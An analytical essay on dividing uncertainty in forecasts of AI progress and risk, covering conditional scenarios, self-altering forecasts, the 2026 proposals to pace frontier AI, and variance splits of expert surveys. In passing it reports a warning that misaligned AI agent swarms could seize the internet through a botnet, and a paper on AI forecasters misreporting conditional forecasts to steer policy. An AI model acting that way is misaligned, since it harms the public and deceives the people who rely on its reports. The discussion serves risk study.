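The returns to automated research are the extra progress gained when AI systems do more of the work of AI research. Sarma and colleagues describe three accounts of these returns. In the first, AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and outsiders have years to watch it happen. In the second, automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a lab before anyone outside notices. In the third, shortages of hardware, data or new ideas hold progress back for a decade or more, even after AI can do all the research. People who hold these accounts would still disagree if every lab published its budget and every future law were known, so the returns to automated research belong in the model category.

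Evidence that AI does more of the research does not settle the question, because the extra automation may be needed just to maintain the existing pace. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. That counts against the view that bottlenecks already cancel the gains, but leaves open how long the acceleration can last.

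### Why the pace of progress is not a scenario

Surveys about AI's effects often define their scenarios by the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and four other groups about slow, moderate and rapid progress, and defined each by what AI can do in 2030, as LEAP does. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. Respondents also gave each scenario a probability, which designers of emissions scenarios do not do. Economists gave 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress.

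Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, likewise start from modest, substantial and extreme paths of AI ability and calculate how each affects wages, employment and growth. This suits economists, whose models take AI's abilities as given, much as climate models take emissions as given. It is less suited to the study of AI risk, where the pace of progress also needs explaining. Rapid progress requires choices to fund and permit it, a mechanism that gives research strong returns, and some luck in discovery. Sorting futures by pace is like sorting climate projections by their warmth in 2050 and calling the warm group a scenario, when that group would contain more runs from sensitive models as well as more runs with high emissions.

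The following invented numbers give the probability of rapid progress in four equally likely cases.

| | Strong returns to automated research | Weak returns |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy spending | 60% | 10% |
| Restrained spending | 20% | 2% |

Chance accounts for the rest, since even heavy spending and strong returns produce rapid progress only 60% of the time. The four figures add up to 92, and the strong-returns column makes up 80 of that. A forecaster who assumes rapid progress should therefore raise the probability of strong returns from 50% to 80 ÷ 92, or 87%. Assuming a particular emissions path, by contrast, gives no information about which climate model is right.

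Now suppose that catastrophe has a 9% chance if returns are strong and a 1% chance if they are weak, whatever the pace of progress. The risk is then about 8% in futures with rapid progress and about 4% in the others. In this example, a law that restrained spending would not reduce the risk at all, even though the risk is half as high in the slower futures. Likewise, the fivefold gap that LEAP's experts see between rapid and slow progress does not measure how much risk a deliberate slowdown would remove.

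Scenarios that match the climate method have to specify actions, such as a legal limit on training or a doubling of investment, and treat the pace of progress as a result. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions of this kind, about how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

### Where the analogy breaks

Climate models start from the same physics, such as the conservation of energy, and all give temperatures in degrees. Accounts of AI progress have no shared equations and often no shared output. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the speed of an AI "takeoff" by the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If a lab kept its best systems to itself, a takeoff could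 be fast by Bostrom's measure before it showed up in Christiano's. The variance between answers is meaningful only if they estimate the same quantity, so an analyst has to ask everyone for the same one. Turning accounts into explicit models that others can run also helps. Sarma and colleagues found few independent models of this kind, and no systematic effort by outside researchers to reproduce the influential ones.

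No one can rerun the history of AI from slightly different starting points, as climate scientists do with a climate model in a large ensemble, but there are two partial substitutes. A modeller can add random events to a model of AI progress and run it thousands of times, although the spread of results will depend on the sizes the modeller chose for those events. An interviewer can also ask a forecaster to assume a particular law and a particular return to research, then give a range for the date of AGI. The remaining range reflects the forecaster's estimate of chance, but it may also include doubts about mechanisms the question didn't fix, so it is best read as an upper limit on the chance the forecaster sees.

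A large panel may provide much less independent evidence than its size suggests. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their forecasts is only as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. A panel of 330 experts is then equivalent to about two independent forecasters if ρ is 0.5, and to about ten even if ρ is only 0.1.

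Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions from the same data. A panel that shares sources can therefore disagree widely and still be wrong in the same direction. Asking forecasters which sources and arguments they relied on would show how much these overlap. Recruiting historians of technology, econometricians and cognitive scientists, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, should lower the correlation, provided the newcomers don't rely only on the same few reports.

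The last mismatch concerns outcomes that can happen only once. A climate model gives a temperature for every year, whereas an existential catastrophe either happens or does not. Suppose one account puts the risk at 1% and another at 9%, and both are equally likely to be right. The overall risk is 5%, and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The two accounts lie 0.04 either side of the average, so the variance between them is 0.04², or 0.0016, about 3% of the total. That share understates the value of research, because finding the right account would move the estimated risk from 5% to 1% or 9%. For rare events it is better to divide the spread of the probabilities themselves rather than the variance of the outcome. The ordinary method still works for quantities that can be measured every year, such as spending on chips or the length of task that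 AI can complete.

### Forecasts that change the choices

Forecasts of danger can alter the choices that determine the danger, in climate research as well as in AI. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, judged that behaviour which responds to information is "largely intractable" for prediction, and saw scope for combining conditional probabilities with scenarios. But temperature responds so slowly to emissions that people's reactions to a forecast for 2040 probably won't make it much less accurate. Reactions to an AI forecast can affect its accuracy much sooner, because a lab can postpone a training run within weeks.

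The effect can go in either direction. Forecasts that AGI is close attract money and talent, which may bring it closer. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, an observation about the growth of computing power that chipmakers turned into a shared schedule. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, self-fulfilling effects are strongest where the people who see a forecast also largely determine the outcome, as traders do in financial markets. AI lab leaders are in a similar position because they read forecasts, publish their own and set the budgets.

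A warning, on the other hand, can become inaccurate because people act on it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a government leaves AI alone and 2% if it imposes limits, and the probability of limits is five times the published forecast. Publishing a forecast of 10% makes limits 50% likely, which lowers the risk to 6%, so the forecast is too high. Publishing 6% makes limits only 30% likely, which raises the risk to 7.6%, so that forecast is too low. The only accurate forecast is about 7.1%, which makes limits about 36% likely and the risk about 7.1%.

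With a different government, there may be no accurate forecast. If ministers impose limits whenever the published risk is at least 5%, and only then, any forecast of 5% or more leads to a risk of 2%, and any lower forecast leads to a risk of 10%. But the two conditional forecasts, 10% without limits and 2% with them, remain correct however ministers react.

This feedback can also hide disagreement. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10% without limits on AI and 4% with them, and another puts it at 2% and 1%. Both think a government will impose limits only if AI proves very dangerous, so the first expects limits and the second doesn't. Their overall forecasts are then 4% and 2%, which look close, although their forecasts for a world without limits are 10% and 2%.

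*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which deals with AI systems used as forecasters, points out that a forecaster making conditional forecasts can influence which action people take by misreporting what would follow from each. Someone who wants AI limits could exaggerate the risk of going without them, and once a government imposes limits, nobody can check the exaggerated figure. The paper proposes making forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses.

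### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

The 2026 proposals to slow AI development are an example of this feedback. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, and that there is a real risk of losing control of the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their model uncertainty about how much automated research would speed up progress became a reason to give governments and companies an option to slow down that they do not yet have.

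The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on labs to agree on a joint framework for pacing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September. The same month, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents more capable than OpenAI's but similarly misaligned might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each lab, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

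In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He still opposed a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps improve later ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

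The order of events fits the idea that forecasts changed choices, but does not prove it. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind, the acceleration of progress and the OpenAI incident, and we can't know whether he would have changed his mind without the incident. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The motive matters to forecasters because if labs respond to evidence of danger, new evidence should change their plans, but if they respond mainly to competition, their plans will depend more on what rivals do.

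How much delay a waiting period would add is also uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models will follow once full self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Only the longer wait comes near the year or two Amodei hoped for. Both totals are probably too high, since a lab can keep doing research with older models while it waits.

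An analyst could turn these proposals into three scenarios: no waiting period, a 14-day wait at Anthropic alone, and a 90-day wait required by law at every US frontier lab. A forecaster asked to suppose that Congress has passed the 90-day wait may infer that something frightening happened first, and give a higher risk estimate for that reason. The question should therefore state that events up to the vote are the same in every scenario.

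### The same choice from outside and from inside

An outside researcher in December 2026 does not know whether Anthropic will start pretraining in January, because the company has said it will extend the delay if its safety progress is disappointing. This is scenario uncertainty for the researcher but a decision for Anthropic's managers.

The managers still face scenario uncertainty about their rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Even when a lab settles its own choice, the outcome can become less certain. Suppose there are two rival labs, and safety researchers gain 12 months if both wait, one month if only one waits and nothing if neither does. An outsider who thinks each lab is equally likely to wait, independently of the other, faces four equally likely results of 12, 1, 1 and 0 months, with a variance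 of about 24. If one lab commits to waiting, the result is either 12 months or 1, and the variance rises to about 30. If it commits to not waiting, the result is either 1 month or 0, and the variance falls to 0.25.

In this example, a government that can require both labs to wait has no uncertainty about what either will do, and gets the full 12 months. If one lab were in another country, the government would face the same problem as a single lab. A breakdown of AI forecasts should therefore give results for each combination of choices, so that labs and governments can each set aside the combinations their own decisions rule out.

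## Dividing the spread of expert forecasts

A survey of forecasters resembles a climate ensemble, with people in place of models. But one run of a climate model produces a single temperature for each year, whereas a forecaster can give a range. The spread of a panel's forecasts therefore includes each forecaster's own uncertainty as well as the differences between forecasters.

### The law of total variance

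Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2035, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and another expects it in 2045, with a standard deviation of 8 years. An analyst can combine their views by picking one of the two at random, drawing a date from that person's distribution, and repeating this many times. The resulting pooled distribution covers every date that either forecaster considers possible.

Its variance follows from a little algebra. Let m be the mean of the pooled distribution, here 2040, and let forecaster i have a mean of mᵢ and a variance of vᵢ. The distance of a drawn date Y from m is (Y − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m), so its square is

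(Y − m)² = (Y − mᵢ)² + (mᵢ − m)² + 2(Y − mᵢ)(mᵢ − m)

Now average this over all the dates drawn from forecaster i. The first term averages to vᵢ, and the second is constant. The third averages to zero, because dates above and below the forecaster's own mean cancel out. Averaging the remaining terms over all the forecasters gives the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the vᵢ + variance of the mᵢ

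The average of the vᵢ is the within-forecaster variance, and the variance of the mᵢ is the between-forecaster variance. For the two AGI forecasters, the within-forecaster variance is (9 + 64) ÷ 2, or 36.5. Their means are 5 years on either side of 2040, so the between-forecaster variance is 25. The total is 61.5, of which 59% is within forecasters and 41% between them.

Finding out which of the two has the right distribution would reduce the variance by 41% on average, assuming that one of them does and that each is equally likely to be right.

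### An even split in the first LEAP waves

Murphy and colleagues used this law to get their roughly even split for LEAP's first three waves. For questions about quantities, such as the share of work hours that generative AI will assist, each expert usually gave the values they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers, pooled the curves and divided the variance. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance was within forecasters and 51% was between them.

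The split between uncertainty within forecasters and disagreement among them varies by question. For the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide, 53% of the variance was within forecasters for both 2027 and 2030. For AI-discovered drugs' share of sales, the within-forecaster part rose from 41% for 2027 to 48% for 2040, so disagreement made up less of the variance at the longer range. For work hours, the within-forecaster part instead fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, while the standard deviation of the pooled distribution grew from 5.7 to 22 percentage points.

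The experts' raw answers provide a check that does not depend on fitted curves. Half of the experts gave central forecasts between 9% and 30% for assisted work hours in 2030, and the typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, was 9% to 28%. The two ranges are almost equally wide, which is consistent with a nearly even split.

Murphy and colleagues warn that the pooled distribution may not be the panel's best forecast. Pooling this way can worsen calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. But the pooled distribution does describe the range of expert opinion, which is what a study of disagreement needs.

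### Adding scenarios to the split

A two-way split cannot show what forecasters disagree about. Two economists may forecast different growth rates because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues designed a four-way split to test this.

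Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US economic growth, labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and other quantities for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a scenario and then under each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

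For the outcomes in the split, respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues therefore merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one and inferred its distribution. If a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability of p, the overall mean must equal p × the rapid mean + (1 − p) × the merged scenario's mean, so the merged scenario's mean can be calculated from the other values. Similar arithmetic gives its variance.

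They then applied the law of total variance twice, first to scenarios and then to forecasters. With Y for the outcome, R for the scenario and I for a forecaster picked at random, E for an average and V for a variance, the formula is

V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

In order, the four terms measure:

- how unsure each forecaster is about the outcome, given the scenario
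- how much forecasters' expectations differ, given the scenario
- how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen
- how much forecasters differ over the probability of each scenario

The last two terms also depend on how much outcomes differ between the two scenarios. If rapid progress made no difference to growth, both would be zero.

### A worked example with two forecasters

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with invented forecasts of growth in 2030. Standard deviations are in brackets.

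| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% (0.9) | 2.0% (0.6) |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

The forecasters give rapid progress an average probability of 25%. Forecaster A considers it four times as likely as B does, so in the rapid scenario A gets a weight of 0.8 and B gets 0.2. Mean growth in that scenario is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0, or 7.6%. In the other scenario, A has a weight of 0.4 and B has 0.6, and mean growth is 2.24%, which is 5.36 percentage points lower.

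The first term averages the variances inside the scenarios: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.

For the second, A and B lie 0.4 and 1.6 points from the mean in the rapid scenario, which gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6², or 0.64. In the other scenario they lie 0.24 and 0.16 points from the mean, and the variance is 0.04. Weighting the two variances by 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.19.

The third term multiplies the variance of a yes-or-no event, p(1 − p), by 5.36². This gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 5.36² = 6.90 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 × 5.36² = 2.59 for B, for an average of 4.74.

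For the fourth, the two probabilities lie 0.15 either side of their average, so the term is 0.15² × 5.36², or 0.65.

The total is 6.05. Differences between scenarios account for 89% of it, with 78% from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur and 11% from their disagreement about the probabilities. The remaining 11% is within scenarios, with 8% from the forecasters' own uncertainty and 3% from their disagreement. In this example Cunningham would be right, because A and B disagree more about the pace of AI than about its effects.

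The simpler two-way split attributes 11% of the same total to differences between forecasters, while the two disagreement terms in the four-way split add up to 14%. Shares from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

### What the survey found

The real answers are very different from the example. The table gives percentages of the total variance, which may not add up exactly because of rounding.

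| Forecast | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth 2030, all experts | 79.1 | 15.5 | 5.4 |
| Growth 2050, all experts | 69.1 | 26.3 | 4.6 |
| Participation 2030, AI experts | 83.0 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Participation 2050, AI experts | 34.0 | 61.7 | 4.3 |
| Participation 2050, superforecasters | 71.8 | 25.4 | 2.7 |

Most of the variance in forecasts of 2030 growth comes from individual experts' uncertainty about what would happen even if they knew the pace of AI progress. Differences between scenarios account for 5.4% of the variance, and disagreement about the probability of rapid progress contributes only 0.4 percentage points of that. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

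Disagreement within scenarios accounts for a larger share of the variance in forecasts for 2050 than for 2030, on all five outcomes and for both economists and AI experts. The change is greatest in AI experts' forecasts of labor force participation, where the total standard deviation rises from 3.9 to 6.9 percentage points. In terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation, disagreement within scenarios grows about twelvefold, from 2.4 to 29, while the experts' own uncertainty grows by only about a quarter, from 12.9 to 16.0. The typical AI expert is only a little less sure about 2050 than about 2030, but the experts' central forecasts are much further apart.

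No single percentage describes how much AI experts disagree. Differences between forecasters account for 51% of the spread in LEAP, far above the shares here for 2030. The two surveys used different methods, but the difference in questions probably matters more. Economic growth has a long record, which the survey displayed on screen, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it. AI's share of drug sales has hardly any record, so experts have less shared evidence on which to base their central forecasts.

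### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

Disagreement about pace contributes little partly because the fourth term is the variance of the forecasters' probabilities multiplied by the square of the gap between scenarios. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, that gap is about one percentage point, and differences between scenarios make up 5.1% of the variance. If 14% of the economists had been certain that progress would be rapid and the other 86% certain that it would not, disagreement about pace would have been about as large as possible, but it would still have contributed only 5.1%, compared with 16.1% for disagreement within scenarios.

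The result therefore depends on the respondents' belief that even rapid progress would change growth only slightly. People who expect rapid progress to cause explosive growth would forecast a much larger gap between scenarios, and their disagreement about pace would account for more of the spread. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not include the most extreme views. They also capped growth at 10% when they calculated variances, to stop a few outliers from dominating. Under rapid progress, at least a quarter of AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more for 2050, so the cap reduced the measured gap.

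A mismatch in dates could also help explain the narrow gap for 2030. "Growth in 2030" means average growth from 2025 to 2029, whereas the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, so some of the abilities in the rapid scenario might arrive after the growth period ends. However, the between-scenario share is also small for 2050.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides another disagreement about pace. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability of 17% to 60%, but rapid progress only 7% to 20%. So most of their disagreement about pace was over slow versus moderate progress, which the split counts as disagreement within a scenario. The effect is probably small. If their probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and moderate progress adds 0.6 points of growth, this disagreement contributes about 0.3² × 0.6², or 0.03, to a total variance of 2.2.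 That is about 1.5%, which is several times the 0.3% that the split assigns to disagreement about pace but far below 16.1%.

The problem is more serious for 2050 because the scenarios don't cover AI progress after 2030. Two experts could both assume slow progress until 2030, but one could expect AGI in 2035 and the other no AGI before 2060. They would probably give very different figures for labor force participation in 2050, and the split would count all of that difference as disagreement within a scenario. The 61.7% for AI experts could therefore include much disagreement about the pace of AI.

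Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that each scenario combines abilities in research, writing, business and robotics, so two people who assume "rapid progress" may imagine different AI. They think the effect was limited, because most of the written reasons that departed from the scenarios described faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. On the evidence so far, their case against Cunningham is fairly strong for 2030 among the kinds of experts they surveyed, and much weaker for 2050.

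### Curves, discarded answers and an ambiguous question

Both surveys turned three numbers from each forecaster into a complete distribution, and this step can greatly change the variance. Hanea, a researcher on expert judgment at the University of Melbourne, notes that fitting a standard curve to an expert's percentiles adds information the expert did not provide. This information mostly concerns the tails.

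For growth in 2030, the median economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0%. A normal curve through those points has a variance of about 1.4 and puts the probability of growth above 10% at less than one in a billion. But an economist who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will raise growth to about 10% could give the same three percentiles. Placing the top tenth of the distribution at 10% raises the variance to about 6.3, more than four times as large. Karger and colleagues used normal curves for growth and other standard curves for quantities with limits, such as percentages.

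The fitted curves also affected which answers they kept. The inferred variance for slow and moderate progress was sometimes negative, which is impossible, so they removed those answers. They note that the error could come from either the respondent or the curve.

A consistent forecaster can fail this test. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 9% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Otherwise she expects growth of 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Her overall 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are then about 1.3%, 2.1% and 3.4%. Rapid progress barely affects them, because nearly all the growth rates she considers likely in that scenario are above her 90th percentile. A normal curve fitted to these percentiles has a variance of about 0.7, but the rapid scenario alone should contribute about 3. The method would infer a negative variance for the other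 scenario and remove her answers.

This rule tends to remove people who think rapid progress is unlikely but would transform the economy. Their forecasts depend most on the scenario, so removing them probably lowered the between-scenario share. For growth in 2030, Karger and colleagues discarded 22% of AI experts' answers, 17% of superforecasters' and 38% of the public's.

Even before anyone fits a curve to the forecasts, a question's wording can make uncertainty indistinguishable from expected disagreement. LEAP, for example, asked what share of its panelists would pick "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. Suppose one forecaster is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that half the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is an even chance of either spectacular progress, which everyone would call rapid, or very little, which nobody would. Both should answer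 50%, although the first expects the panel to disagree and the second is uncertain how much progress there will be.

The LEAP team defended the question by arguing that they can score answers against a later vote, and that a panel judges better than any one member. Critics replied that many respondents had probably given their own probability of rapid progress instead, so nobody can be sure what the average answer of 23% means. The dispute does not affect the 49% and 51% split, which uses only questions where experts gave a range.

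Karger and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking for probabilities, but they asked how likely a panel of experts was to reach each verdict. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks a panel would judge correctly nine times out of ten. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Using that figure to weight the rapid scenario nearly doubles the scenario's influence on the split.

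### Dividing forecasts of a yes-or-no event

For a yes-or-no event such as existential catastrophe, the variance between forecasts can be a small share of the total variance even when the forecasts are far apart, as with the earlier accounts that put the risk at 1% and 9%. The gap was much wider in a study of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, where a worried group's median forecast was 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's median of 0.12%.

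The average forecast is 10.06%, and the total variance is 0.1006 × 0.8994, or 0.0905. The two forecasts are each 0.0994 from the average, so the between-forecaster variance is 0.0994², or 0.0099. This is 10.9% of the total, and the other 89.1% is within-forecaster variance.

The between-forecaster share is low because most of the variance comes from not knowing whether the event will happen, and that would still be uncertain if we learned that the right forecast was 20%. Calculating variance also involves squaring the differences between probabilities, which shrinks small differences. If one of two forecasters says p and the other says zero, the between-forecaster share is p ÷ (2 − p). With p at 20% this is 11.1%, so the share would hardly change even if the sceptics were certain that no catastrophe would happen.

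Entropy is another measure of uncertainty, and is more sensitive to small probabilities. It is the average surprise on learning the outcome, which for a yes-or-no event is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With base-2 logarithms, the entropy of the average forecast is 0.471. The entropies of the two forecasts are 0.722 and 0.013, which average 0.368. The difference, 0.103, is the between-forecaster part, or 22% of the total.

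Log odds show the size of the disagreement more clearly than probabilities do. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 (0.2/0.8), and 0.12% corresponds to odds of about 0.0012. These odds differ by a factor of 208, which is a difference of 5.3 in natural log odds. A piece of evidence shifts every forecaster's log odds by the same amount if they agree on its strength. If the evidence is twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it is not, it doubles the odds. A sceptic at 0.12% would need almost eight independent pieces of such evidence to reach 20%.

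| Forecasts | Between-forecaster share of variance | Between-forecaster share of entropy | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 16.7% | 13% | 1.8 |
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.9% | 22% | 5.3 |
| 2% and 0.012% | 1.0% | 12% | 5.1 |

Measured by variance, people who say 60% and 20% disagree more than people who say 20% and 0.12%, even though moving someone from 20% to 60% would take much less evidence than moving someone from 0.12% to 20%. Dividing both 20% and 0.12% by ten cuts the share of variance due to disagreement from 10.9% to 1.0%, but hardly changes the gap in log odds.

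Log odds do not divide disagreement into shares, because a forecaster who gives one probability has no spread on this scale. They also give a great deal of weight to differences between tiny probabilities. On this scale, the gap between one in a million and one in a billion is larger than the gap between 20% and 0.12%, but the difference between those tiny probabilities would rarely affect a government's decision. Variance is better for measuring how much more accurate a forecast could become, and log odds are better for measuring how much evidence would bring two forecasters into agreement.

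### Why disagreement is not the reducible part

Between-forecaster variance cannot be assumed to be reducible ignorance, nor within-forecaster variance irreducible uncertainty. Experts may disagree about a question that research cannot settle, and a question that leaves them all unsure may still be answerable.

Suppose a lab has tested a new model for dangerous abilities and will publish the result on Monday. Every forecaster gives a 50% chance that the model failed. All the variance is within forecasters, and it will disappear on Monday. Now suppose a legislature votes next year on a law whose value depends on whether a war interrupts chip production before 2040. One forecaster gives such a war a 20% chance and another 60%. If no evidence anyone could get before the vote would show who is closer to the truth, their disagreement is irreducible for that decision.

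Disagreement can also disappear without anyone learning anything. The two forecasters who expected AGI in 2035 and 2045 might decide that neither has the better argument and both adopt the pooled distribution. The between-forecaster share would fall from 41% to zero, but the total variance would still be 61.5, all of it now within each forecaster's own distribution. A panel whose members take one another's views seriously will therefore show less disagreement than a panel of stubborn people with the same knowledge.

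New evidence can increase disagreement between forecasters. Suppose two people both expect AGI in 2050, with a standard deviation of 12 years. One joins a lab, sees confidential results and moves to 2032, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The average variance within forecasters falls from 144 to 76.5, but their means now lie 9 years either side of 2041, which adds a between-forecaster variance of 81. The total rises to 157.5, and the between-forecaster share goes from zero to 51%, even though one forecaster knows more.

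Disagreement also does not reliably show when forecasts are likely to be wrong. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) proved that, under certain conditions that include normally distributed variables, the amount of disagreement in a pooled distribution does not help to predict the squared error. In their basic example, the outcome is the sum of three components. Two forecasters each know a different component, and neither knows the third.

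Suppose, for example, that the outcome depends only on the two known components, which are unrelated and average zero, and that each forecaster sees one of them. If both components are +2, both forecasters predict 2 and agree, but the outcome is 4, so their average forecast is wrong by 2. If the components are +2 and −2, the forecasters predict 2 and −2, but the outcome is zero, so their average forecast is right. Disagreement depends on the difference between the two components, whereas the error in the average forecast depends on their sum. When the components are normally distributed and equally variable, the difference gives no information about the sum.

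A funder can still use the split, as long as it does not treat the shares as measures of what research can achieve. For growth in 2030, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 15.5% of the variance. Roughly that much would disappear if one of the experts had the right account of AI's economic effects and the others adopted it. The figure does not include further reductions from evidence that none of them has yet.

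### Ensembles in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often treat disagreement as reducible. To estimate how sure a system should be, they train several models on the same data, usually from different random starting points, and compare the predictions. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes the standard method, which is the entropy calculation from the catastrophe example. It treats the average entropy of the individual predictions as aleatoric, and the uncertainty due to differences between them as epistemic and "in principle reducible". For forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, this method would label 22% of the uncertainty epistemic. Some researchers use variance as well as entropy, as in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025). The variance calculation would label 10.9% of the uncertainty epistemic for the same two forecasts.

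Treating disagreement between models as reducible ignorance has a reasonable basis in machine learning. Models with the same design and training data differ mainly because several settings of the model fit the data about equally well. More data of the same kind rule out some of those settings and bring the predictions closer together. Researchers can test this by adding data and retraining the models. A panel of AI experts meets none of these conditions. Its members have read different things, reason in different ways and may not mean the same thing by AGI, and there are no past arrivals of AGI for them to learn from.

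Even in machine learning, reducible error can be mislabeled as aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026) describes this happening when every model in an ensemble is too simple for the problem, such as a set of straight lines fitted to a curved relationship. The models agree with one another but all miss the curve, so the method counts their shared error as aleatoric, although a better model would remove it. According to the paper, the problem disappears when the models are flexible enough. Experts who share a mistaken assumption about AI would produce the same pattern, but that fix isn't available for them.

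The opposite mistake is also possible. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) compares programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in medical scans. A blurred scan contains less information, which is an aleatoric problem, but it can also differ from the scans used to train the programs, so the programs may disagree more. The study concludes that variance and entropy measures cannot easily be assigned to either kind of uncertainty.

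*Position* (2025) argues that well-known methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete and can underestimate it. It also cites studies in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together, which suggests that the methods had not separated the two.

Researchers in the field do not treat all disagreement the same way. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) counts disagreement among models as epistemic, but uses disagreement among the people who labelled the data as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. On one dataset, its aleatoric estimates correlated with the labellers' disagreement at 0.74 to 0.79. The reasoning is that careful people give different labels to an ambiguous text, and more data would not make the text clearer.

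Experts on AI can disagree because a question is ambiguous or because they have too little data. The term "AGI" is ambiguous, so if they differ over whether a system that fails at a few simple tasks qualifies, further tests of the system may not bring them together. A few more years of results could narrow their disagreement over how quickly AI systems will learn to do those tasks.

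## Using models of AI progress as the ensemble

Researchers can rerun a quantitative model of AI progress from different starting points, which they cannot do with a panel of experts. Such a model uses equations to turn assumptions about computing power, research staff and algorithms into predicted dates or levels of ability. Running several of these models many times each under the same scenarios would be the closest counterpart to the climate procedure.

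### Designing the comparison

The analyst first writes each scenario as a path for something people choose, such as how much computing power the leading AI companies buy each year. One scenario might continue current investment growth, another freeze investment at its 2027 level, and a third add a 90-day waiting period. Every model has to run on the same paths.

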